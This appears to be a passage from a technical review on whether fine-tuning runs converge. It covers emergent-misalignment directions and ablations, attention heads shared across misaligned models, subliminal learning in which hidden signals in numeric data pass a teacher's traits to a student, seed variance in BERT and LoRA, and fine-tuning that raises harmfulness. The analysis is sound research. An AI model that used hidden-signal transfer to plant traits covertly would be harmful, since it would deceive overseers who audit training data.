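In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for emergent misalignment from models fine-tuned on different datasets and argued that these directions converge. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, though they report that the cosine similarities between the directions are mostly above 0.8.

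Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by removing it from the activations while the model runs, which is called ablation. If the direction v has length 1 and h is the activation, they replace h with h − (h·v)v. As Haseeb and Tahir (2026) note in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Soligo and colleagues could suppress misaligned behaviour across models, which would be hard to explain if each model had its own unrelated direction.

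However, the direction v compares two kinds of answer inside one model, so it doesn't measure what fine-tuning changed. The starting model may already separate harmful from harmless advice along nearly the same direction. If so, every fine-tuned copy would inherit that direction, and high cosines would be weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the copies in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of directions from a frozen model and finds that four unrelated domains share them. Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Fine-tuning on harmful examples therefore seems to strengthen directions that the starting model already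 contains. That would favour similar changes in every copy, whatever the seed, but the result comes from varying the domain, not the seed.

### When the datasets are less alike

Li and colleagues suspected that the high cosines came from the choice of datasets. In the commonly used datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, people ask for advice and get it. Li and colleagues added the insecure code dataset and one of unpopular tastes, in which the model says it likes, for instance, out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical advice and the tastes as code, keeping the content. The table gives cosines between the directions they extracted from two 32-billion-weight models, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5.

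| Starting model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | medical advice and tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
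| Qwen | medical advice and tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The cosines stay high for datasets in a similar format, but not for some of the others. The same medical advice written as code gave a cosine of only 0.46, so format alone has a large effect.

Li and colleagues then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.48% of the time before ablation. Ablating the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while ablating the direction found in the insecure-code model, which had the same starting weights, raised it to 15.28%.

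This is good evidence against a single direction that every misaligned model shares. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the comparison covers one model at one layer and doesn't include a random direction. Haseeb and Tahir warn that a direction computed from answers can reflect their content and style as well as their harmfulness. If the insecure-code model tends to write its bad answers in a different style, that alone will lower the cosine. A shared advice-giving style may likewise have raised the cosines among the advice datasets.

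The models' behaviour also depends on their data. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the starting model's activations. The further away the question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

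None of these comparisons varies only the seed. Runs that differ only in seed use data with the same format and content, so they resemble the pairs with high cosines more than the pairs with low ones. The dispute over the misalignment direction is therefore only weak evidence against convergence between seeds, though it does show that a shared starting point isn't enough to determine the direction when the data can vary.

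### The same attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether misaligned models also use the same parts of the network. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports datasets, then looked at its attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The model has 16 heads in each of its 36 layers.

They first computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless answers. They then ran the starting model, replaced one head's output with that of the same head in the fine-tuned model, and measured how far this moved a later layer's activations towards the misalignment direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads before that layer to rank the heads for each fine-tuned model.

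Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If the top fives were independent random draws, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. That baseline is too easy to beat, because all the selected heads lie in the six layers just before the one where the measurement was made, where heads may have a large effect in any model. The three directions also came from the same answer pairs, which the medical model had written. The full rankings agreed less closely, with rank correlations from 0.46 to 0.60.

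The next test is more informative because it measures behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's five top heads with the starting model's outputs and had each modified model answer nine questions 16 times each. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, unchanged model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
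|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads clearly contribute to misalignment in the financial and sports models, and less so in the medical one. To test whether the three shared heads have the same effect in each model, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another. They then measured how strongly the recipient favored harmful answers over harmless ones from a fixed list. On average, the transplanted outputs had between 0.59 and 1.19 times the effect of the recipient's own. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least on the nine questions tested.

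This fits the earlier account of why fine-tuned models can be averaged, in which fine-tuning keeps the roles that pretraining assigned. But the experiment again varied the data and not the seed, which was 0 in all three runs. If that seed also set the random starting values of the LoRA matrices, the models shared those values as well as their pretrained weights. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their results don't establish whether the same heads recur with other training seeds.

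### Changing the learning schedule

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) addressed the question about seeds more directly by keeping the starting model and the data the same. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning could reach a different solution that fits the harmful examples equally well but leaves the model better behaved elsewhere.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which set how the step size changes during a run. In some runs the step size fell smoothly, sometimes with restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. In others it rose and fell in cycles. These changes in step size might push a run out of one low-loss region and into another.

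A language model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how harmless they were and how well they matched human values. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score, and recorded the largest score gap. It was 16 to 17 points on 24 questions, about 4 on 200 general questions, and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful topics. Because the gap shrank as the number of questions grew, it was probably mostly noise. Most of the other differences between runs followed the training loss, and runs that fitted the harmful examples more closely had worse scores.

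The result supports convergence in average behaviour, though only for one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may have reached the same minimum or different minima that both produce misalignment. Measuring the loss barrier between two runs would help distinguish these possibilities. The scores are also averages, which can hide differences on individual questions. Changing the learning schedule may disturb training more than changing the seed does, but it doesn't reproduce the effect of seeing the examples in another order.

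### How a student inherits its teacher's traits

Subliminal learning shows more directly that shared weights matter. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the effect. In the main experiment, a language model instructed to love owls (the teacher) wrote sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on these numbers, an ordinary copy of the same starting model (the student) also favoured owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection with them. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, this happened mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1.

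Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core for a single small step. Let w0 be the weights that both models start from, and let w0 + d be the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. The output Jacobian J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight at w0. By the linear approximation introduced earlier, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A small gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

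s = η·JᵀJd

where η is the step size. To see whether this step agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two:

s·d = η·|Jd|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student's step has a component along d whenever the outputs carry any trace of d, and never one in the opposite direction. This doesn't depend on what the inputs mean, which is why a student trained on numbers can pick up a preference for owls.

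For example, suppose there are two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1). Then Jd = 3 − 2 = 1, and the student's step is proportional to (1, 2). Its dot product with d is positive, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. But the student's second weight rises while the teacher's fell, so a trait that depended only on that weight would move the wrong way. By the theorem, if d was one small step down the gradient of the teacher's training loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

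In practice, a student imitates its teacher over many steps, and J changes along the way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) argues that the agreement lasts beyond the first step, based on experiments with 100 seeds on handwritten digits. Zhang and Chen found a limit to this agreement in small networks. As the teacher moved further from the shared start, the student first learned more from it and then less.

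They also showed that a shared start doesn't guarantee transfer. Their teacher recognized both digits and clothing, and extra training had taught it to confuse trousers with sandals. A student with the same starting weights was trained to copy only the teacher's outputs for digits. In a small fully connected network, the student confused the clothes about 41% as often as the teacher did. In convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion carried over, because the outputs for digits contained almost no information about the relevant part of d.

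### When teacher and student start apart

If the student starts from different weights, it has its own Jacobian K. The part of its step that comes from the teacher's change is KᵀJd, and the product of that part with d is (Kd)·(Jd), which can be negative because it is no longer a square. With K = (2, 7) in the example above, Kd = 6 − 7 = −1 and the product is −1. The student's outputs also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and much of the training goes into removing those differences. In addition, d may not mean anything for the student, because its units can be in a different order. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) likewise attributes the guarantee to the identical Jacobians of two models with the same initial weights.

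The theorem therefore neither guarantees nor rules out transfer between unrelated models, and experiments have found cases with and without it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student from the Nemotron family learned nothing about counting letters from a Qwen teacher's text. It scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although direct training raised its score to 80.9%. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. Each setting had one seed.

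Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the things two models can share. They used the 160-million-weight Pythia models from van der Wal and colleagues, and two that they retrained after finding that some released models hadn't started from different initial weights as intended. In the table, a student counts as a success if its probability of naming the teacher's animal was higher than in any control.

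| Pretraining of teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in probability among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer occurred in every row, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining seems to preserve some of that increase, though not in a family of OLMo models, where the same initial weights gave 2.1 points and different ones gave 3.4. The restriction Yang and Park mention, to students with the same base model, is therefore too strict.

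Some of the weak transfer may depend on features of the numbers that any model can pick up. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that matched the teacher's answers only in how often each number appeared at the start. In the Pythia models, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect between copies of the same model.

A shared start also gave little or no advantage in passing on a preference for an animal when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. But those probabilities can reveal the preference even if the text never mentions the animal. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to a larger one.

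### From teachers and students to seeds

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied subliminal learning by measuring how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher's average activations, and how fine-tuning a student on that teacher's numbers shifts the student's. The two shifts pointed in very similar directions. When a student was trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, its shift had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the instructed teacher's shift. Undoing the student's shift along the student's own direction removed more than half of the acquired preference.

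Unlike the misalignment direction, this direction measures what fine-tuning changed. It also suggests that transfer between models is weak because different models represent the same preference along different directions. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own directions to its activations, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the corresponding trait.

However, the teacher and student agree because the student imitates the teacher. Fine-tuning runs with different seeds don't imitate each other, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at zero, and its output is the weight times the input. The data contain two examples with input 1, one labelled +1 and the other −1. A run that starts with the first example raises the weight, and a run that starts with the second lowers it, so the product of their first steps is negative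 even though both runs share the same starting weight, Jacobian and data.

Over a whole run, both seeds see all the examples, so much of this disagreement should cancel. Measuring how much remains requires comparing the seeds' shifts with each other. Comparing each shift with a common reference, such as the teacher's direction, is less informative, because two students that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the teacher can have a cosine with each other anywhere from 0.28 to 1.

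## How much the fine-tuning seed changes results and whether better settings remove the difference

Researchers most often compare fine-tuning seeds by their test scores, which vary for two reasons. Some runs fail to learn the task at all, which better settings can largely prevent. Runs that do learn the task still answer some items differently from one another, even with better settings.

### Why some BERT runs failed

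Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separately varied the two main sources of chance, the output layer's random initial weights and the order of the training data. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT, which has 340 million weights, on four tasks. On each of three small tasks, they ran all 625 combinations of 25 initializations and 25 data orders. On SST-2, a larger task, they used 15 of each. The output layer had only 2,048 weights, about 0.0006% of the network.

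On RTE, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points across all runs, 6.6 on average among runs with the same initial output layer, and 6.7 among runs with the same data order. Dodge and colleagues conclude that the initial output layer and the data order matter about equally. Neither explains much of the spread alone. Most of it seems to depend on the particular combination of the two, much as Yang and Park later found for pretraining.

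Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others, citing significant differences between the best and worst seeds on every task. This test is too lenient because it compares the extremes of as many as 25 seeds. Even if all 25 were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ with a p-value below 0.01, and only three of the eight comparisons gave values far below that. Better evidence is that one initial output layer ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. If the rankings were random, the chance that any layer would reach the top three on all four tasks would be about 1 in 200.

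Failed runs caused much of the spread. On the three small tasks, some models ended up about as accurate as a model that always gives the most common answer. On SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, traced the failed runs to vanishing gradients. In these runs, the gradients in BERT's lower layers were so small that those layers hardly changed. The training loss on RTE stayed near ln 2, the loss expected from random guessing, so the models never learned the task. This rules out overfitting as the cause.

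Mosbach and colleagues found that the number of training steps mattered more than the number of examples, though earlier researchers had blamed small datasets for unstable fine-tuning. They cut three training sets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds. Many more runs failed when they trained for three passes through the smaller sets. When they trained for as many steps as on the full sets, only one run failed, and the variation between seeds returned almost to its original level.

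Part of the problem was a detail of the optimizer. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, which start at zero and are inaccurate at first. The standard version corrects for this, which amounts to multiplying the step size at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by about 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10 and 0.31 at step 100, and this factor approaches 1 later. The original BERT recipe left out the correction, so its steps during the first hundred were three to seven times as large as they would have been with it.

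Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction, kept the learning rate small and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares the two recipes over 25 seeds. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | Standard deviation, original recipe | Standard deviation, new recipe | Mean, original recipe | Mean, new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 4.5 | 2.7 | 50.9 | 67.3 |
| MRPC (F1) | 3.9 | 0.8 | 84.0 | 90.3 |
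| CoLA (correlation with correct labels) | 25.6 | 1.8 | 45.6 | 62.1 |

Comparing standard deviations understates the improvement on RTE. Always giving the most common answer scores about 53%, so the original runs' mean of 50.9% implies that most of them failed. Failed runs have similar scores, which kept the original standard deviation low.

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the training loss on the plane through a pretrained model, a failed model and a successful one. On all three tasks, a barrier separated the failed model from the successful one. So a barrier between two fine-tuned models may just mean that one of them never learned the task. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters with different generalization strategies might explain why CoLA scores in such experiments fall into two groups. Failed training is a simpler explanation, since the failed CoLA model was in a valley with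 a higher training loss.

Failed fine-tuning runs can't explain the spread in HANS scores that McCoy, Min and Linzen found. They used the smaller BERT, for which Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability, and all 100 of their models did well on MNLI.

Successful runs still differed under the new recipe. Across 450 RTE models trained with various settings and seeds, models with almost the same training loss differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples. Training for longer didn't reduce accuracy, even when the training loss reached 0.00001, but it didn't lead every run to the same result.

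### Training the output layer first

A random output layer affects more than its own weights, because the gradients for the pretrained layers pass through it. Let h be the pretrained network's final activations for an input and V the output layer, so that the scores for the possible answers are Vh. Let p be the probabilities that the model computes from these scores, and let y be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for h is

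Vᵀ(p − y)

The first change to the pretrained layers therefore depends on V, which is still random at that point. Suppose the model has one feature h and one output weight v, and training needs to raise the score v·h. The first gradient step increases h if v starts at 0.02 and decreases it if v starts at −0.02. Two runs can therefore begin by moving the same pretrained feature in opposite directions on the same example.

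Kumar and colleagues (2022) avoid this by splitting fine-tuning into two stages. The first stage freezes the pretrained network and trains only the output layer. This makes the loss convex, so every run should approach much the same output layer. The second stage trains the whole network. By then V is similar in every run and the errors p − y are smaller, so the pretrained layers receive smaller and more consistent changes.

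Juneja and colleagues tried this with BERT on MNLI. The convexity gaps between models became much smaller, and the clear clusters disappeared, leaving only a slight outlier. They caution that more uniform models gain less from being combined in an ensemble.

Training the output layer first changed the models' behaviour less than it changed their geometry. Juneja and colleagues report only a slight shift in the distribution of scores on the HANS lexical overlap pairs. The method therefore seems to remove most of the barriers between models without making their predictions on unfamiliar sentences similar, which fits the earlier evidence that models in one basin can make different predictions.

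Giving every run the same random output layer is a weaker remedy. In the CoLA experiment by Juneja and colleagues, data order alone seems to have created a loss barrier between one of the 48 models and the others.

### LoRA's random matrix

LoRA adds a source of chance even when a model needs no new output layer. Each adapted layer uses W0 + BA, where W0 is the frozen pretrained matrix and B and A are the two small trained ones. If W0 has d columns, A has r rows and d columns, where r is a small number called the rank. Training normally starts with B at zero and A random. The product is then zero, and every run begins with exactly the pretrained model's function. (Most versions also multiply BA by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.)

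Let G be the gradient of the loss for the whole weight matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. The second is zero at the start because B is zero. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η therefore sets B to −ηGAᵀ and leaves A as it was, so the layer's weights change by

BA = −η·G·AᵀA

In LoRA, where B starts at zero and A is random, the first gradient step changes the weights by −ηGAᵀA, whereas full fine-tuning would change them by −ηG. Multiplying by AᵀA discards any part of the gradient G that is perpendicular to all r rows of A. Each seed draws a different A, so each run keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in a different random subspace. Even if two runs start from the same function and use the same batch, their first weight changes are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about r/d, or 0.008 for r = 32 and d =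 4,096.

These different moves can have the same effect on the training examples but different effects on other inputs. Suppose a layer has two weights, the rank is 1, and the output for the training input (1, 1) is too high, so that G is (1, 1). If one seed draws A = (1, 0) and another draws A = (0, 1), the weights change by −η(1, 0) in the first run and −η(0, 1) in the second. Both runs lower the output for (1, 1) by η. For the input (1, −1), the first run lowers the output by η and the second raises it by η, whereas full fine-tuning would leave it unchanged.

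The formula covers only the first step. A begins to change once B is no longer zero, and Adam rescales the gradients, so we can't tell from the formula alone how far apart two finished runs will be. A higher rank makes the subspaces overlap more. Starting every run from the same A removes this source of randomness, but the data order can still differ.

LoRA also makes finished runs harder to compare. For any invertible matrix R with r rows and columns,

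BA = (BR⁻¹)(RA)

so very different factors can have the same product. If R simply reverses every sign, one run has the factors B and A and the other has −B and −A. The two models are identical, but averaging their factors gives zero for both, and the averaged model loses everything it learned in fine-tuning. Averaging the products leaves the model unchanged. A test for a loss barrier between LoRA models should therefore mix the products. Otherwise it may find a barrier between two copies of the same function.

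### Different answers behind equal scores

Mosbach and colleagues distinguish the variance of a model's accuracy across seeds from the variance on each test item. The variance on an item is half the chance that one of two runs gets it right and the other gets it wrong.

If two runs differ in this way on a share D of n items, and the changes on different items are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is

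√(D / 2n)

Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel when n is large.

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds each and fine-tuned every model five times. At the standard size, changing the fine-tuning seed changed the answers to 8.5% of MNLI items, although accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. If the seed changed individual answers independently, we would expect about the same standard deviation over MNLI's 9,815 items, so the stable accuracy is no evidence that the models agree.

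Disagreement between models fine-tuned with different seeds rose slightly with model size, from 7.2% for the smallest to 8.6% for the largest, even though the largest was about 10 points more accurate. The pretraining seed's share of the variance, calculated as it was earlier for Sellam and colleagues' models, fell from about 33% to 15%. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

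This noise makes it hard to tell from single runs which items a better model improves on. In one comparison, only the large model was right on 7% of items, and only the standard model was right on 4.5%. But two copies of the standard model disagreed with each other on almost as many items as those two groups combined. Zhong and colleagues had to combine 50 runs per size to establish that the largest model is worse than the smallest on at least 4% of MNLI items.

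The formula also implies that much of the variation left by the improved BERT recipe could come from scattered changes on a small test set, with no run being better overall. Sellam and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies of a smaller BERT disagreed on about 26% of RTE items. On a test set of 278 items, that much disagreement would give a standard deviation of just over 2 points, compared with the 2.7 that remained under the new recipe. On 1,000 subject-object swaps in HANS, however, independent changes would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. That is far too little to explain scores from 0% to 66%, so the seed shifted many answers together.

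Zhou and colleagues provide more recent figures for RoBERTa-large. They call their measure of spread a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so the 12.83 they report for COPA is a standard deviation of almost 13 percentage points. Failed runs may explain spreads this large. The RTE dataset is in both of the benchmark collections they used, and mean accuracy was 84.0% in one and 69.6% in the other, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points in the second. Three successful runs at 84.5% and two that always gave the less common answer and scored 47.3% would produce that mean and standard deviation almost exactly. If this is what happened, most of the seed's apparent effect there came from the kind of failure that Mosbach and colleagues had shown how to avoid five years earlier.

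One of Zhou and colleagues' examples of hidden disagreement cannot be right as reported. On MRPC, mean accuracy was 90.3%, but two models were supposedly both right on only 52.3% of items. Two models that are each wrong on 9.7% of items must both be right on at least 80.6%. Their results for other tasks don't have this problem and still show substantial disagreement.

They also found that answers tended to be more consistent on tasks with larger training sets, but with only 13 tasks, the correlation of 0.41 could easily be due to chance.

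### Recent language models

Studies of larger models usually use only a few seeds, so they can only roughly estimate the spread. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used five in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on two sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and measured its harmfulness as the share it fulfilled.

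Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the Llama model's harmfulness after four passes through Dolly was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

The seed may not cause all of this gap. Fraser and colleagues give the example while discussing tests at temperature 0.7, where a model chooses its words partly at random. If every request had the same 77.5% chance of success, this randomness alone would give a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scores of five identical models would typically span almost 5 points. Real requests vary in difficulty, which lowers this figure, but the largest of many gaps will tend to be larger than a typical one. At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most likely next word, so differences in harmfulness between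 runs come from the seed alone.

Even so, the variation is large enough to change conclusions. The Llama models had higher mean harmfulness at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* found smaller seed effects in patterns of behaviour. It measured 32 cognitive biases by changing an irrelevant detail in a question and scoring how far the model's answers moved, on a scale from −1 to 1. These scores varied little across three LoRA seeds, though slightly more than measures of abilities such as factual knowledge.

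The experiment then gave each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, the instruction data normally used for the other. Bias patterns grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. This fits the view that pretraining shapes behaviour more than the fine-tuning seed does, but the two models also differ in size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining. The paper also assumes that the seed changes only how a bias appears in the answers, not the underlying tendency, so its results can't show whether different seeds change the model internally in different ways.

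The seed also had a large effect on the largest model in these experiments. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to teach a Qwen model to reason in Greek. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 4 billion of its roughly 36 billion weights for each piece of text. They trained one configuration three times, with different seeds for the LoRA matrices and the data order, and tested each model on 1,000 questions.

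| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that training variation is about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error, which is the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, as is usual, the comparable figure for the seed is 1.96 × 4.4, or ±8.6, about two and a half times as large. Scattered changes to individual answers couldn't move the score more than a new set of questions would, so the second run's low score must reflect a shift in many answers together.

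That shift may have little to do with reasoning ability, because the second model often left out the final line where it was supposed to give its answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also report that changing the seed cut one model's success rate on logic statements whose correct label was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model began answering "unknown" instead. Its success rate on the other two labels didn't change. They interpret this as a change in the model's default answer.

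Other behaviour was much more stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. The similar lengths are better evidence of stability than the Greek, because the measure of Greek was already at its maximum, while length has no upper limit. Fine-tuning reliably taught the models the language and style of the training data, but their accuracy depended much more on chance.

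Three runs are too few to measure the spread precisely. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and a single bad run accounts for most of the estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also note that mixtures of experts may be more sensitive to the seed than ordinary models, but they didn't test this.

They later applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to a released version of the Qwen model. The share of answers without the requested line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards had little effect. The seed of the earlier fine-tuning can't explain the improvement, because the comparison is between the same model before and after further training. But the result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning itself depends on its seed.

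### How many runs a comparison needs

Seed variation matters most when researchers compare two recipes. Suppose each recipe's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points. If the recipes are equally good, 95% of such differences fall within 1.96 × 2.8, or about 5.5 points, of zero. A 4-point improvement from one run of each recipe is therefore weak evidence that the new recipe is better.

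Averaging several runs reduces the noise. To detect a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, each recipe needs about

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. For σ = 2 and Δ = 1, this gives 62.7, so each recipe needs 63 runs. A difference of 4 points would need only 4 runs per recipe, because the required number falls with the square of the difference. (With so few runs, a more exact calculation would add one or two.)

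Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the same calculation with a 90% chance of success and their own standard deviation of 4.4. They would have needed about 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect from a single comparison, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run. These numbers are uncertain, because the interval for the standard deviation allows anything from 3 to about 400 runs for the larger effect.

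The researchers had already mistaken noise for a problem with their training data. Over several weeks of disappointing scores, they built five more versions of the data. Training on 15,607 examples chosen for the quality of their reasoning gave a score of 69.5, and training on the same number chosen at random gave 69.0. That difference is far too small to interpret from single runs. The only effect on accuracy that held up was a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, which they estimated from 15 separately trained models.

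Better settings greatly reduce the number of runs such comparisons need, because that number grows with the square of the standard deviation. On MRPC, detecting a 1-point difference with 80% probability would take about 239 runs per recipe at the original BERT recipe's standard deviation of 3.9, but 11 at the 0.8 that Mosbach and colleagues achieved. A larger test set also helps when the variation comes from scattered changes in individual answers, but not when a seed shifts many answers at once, as it did on HANS and in the Greek experiment.
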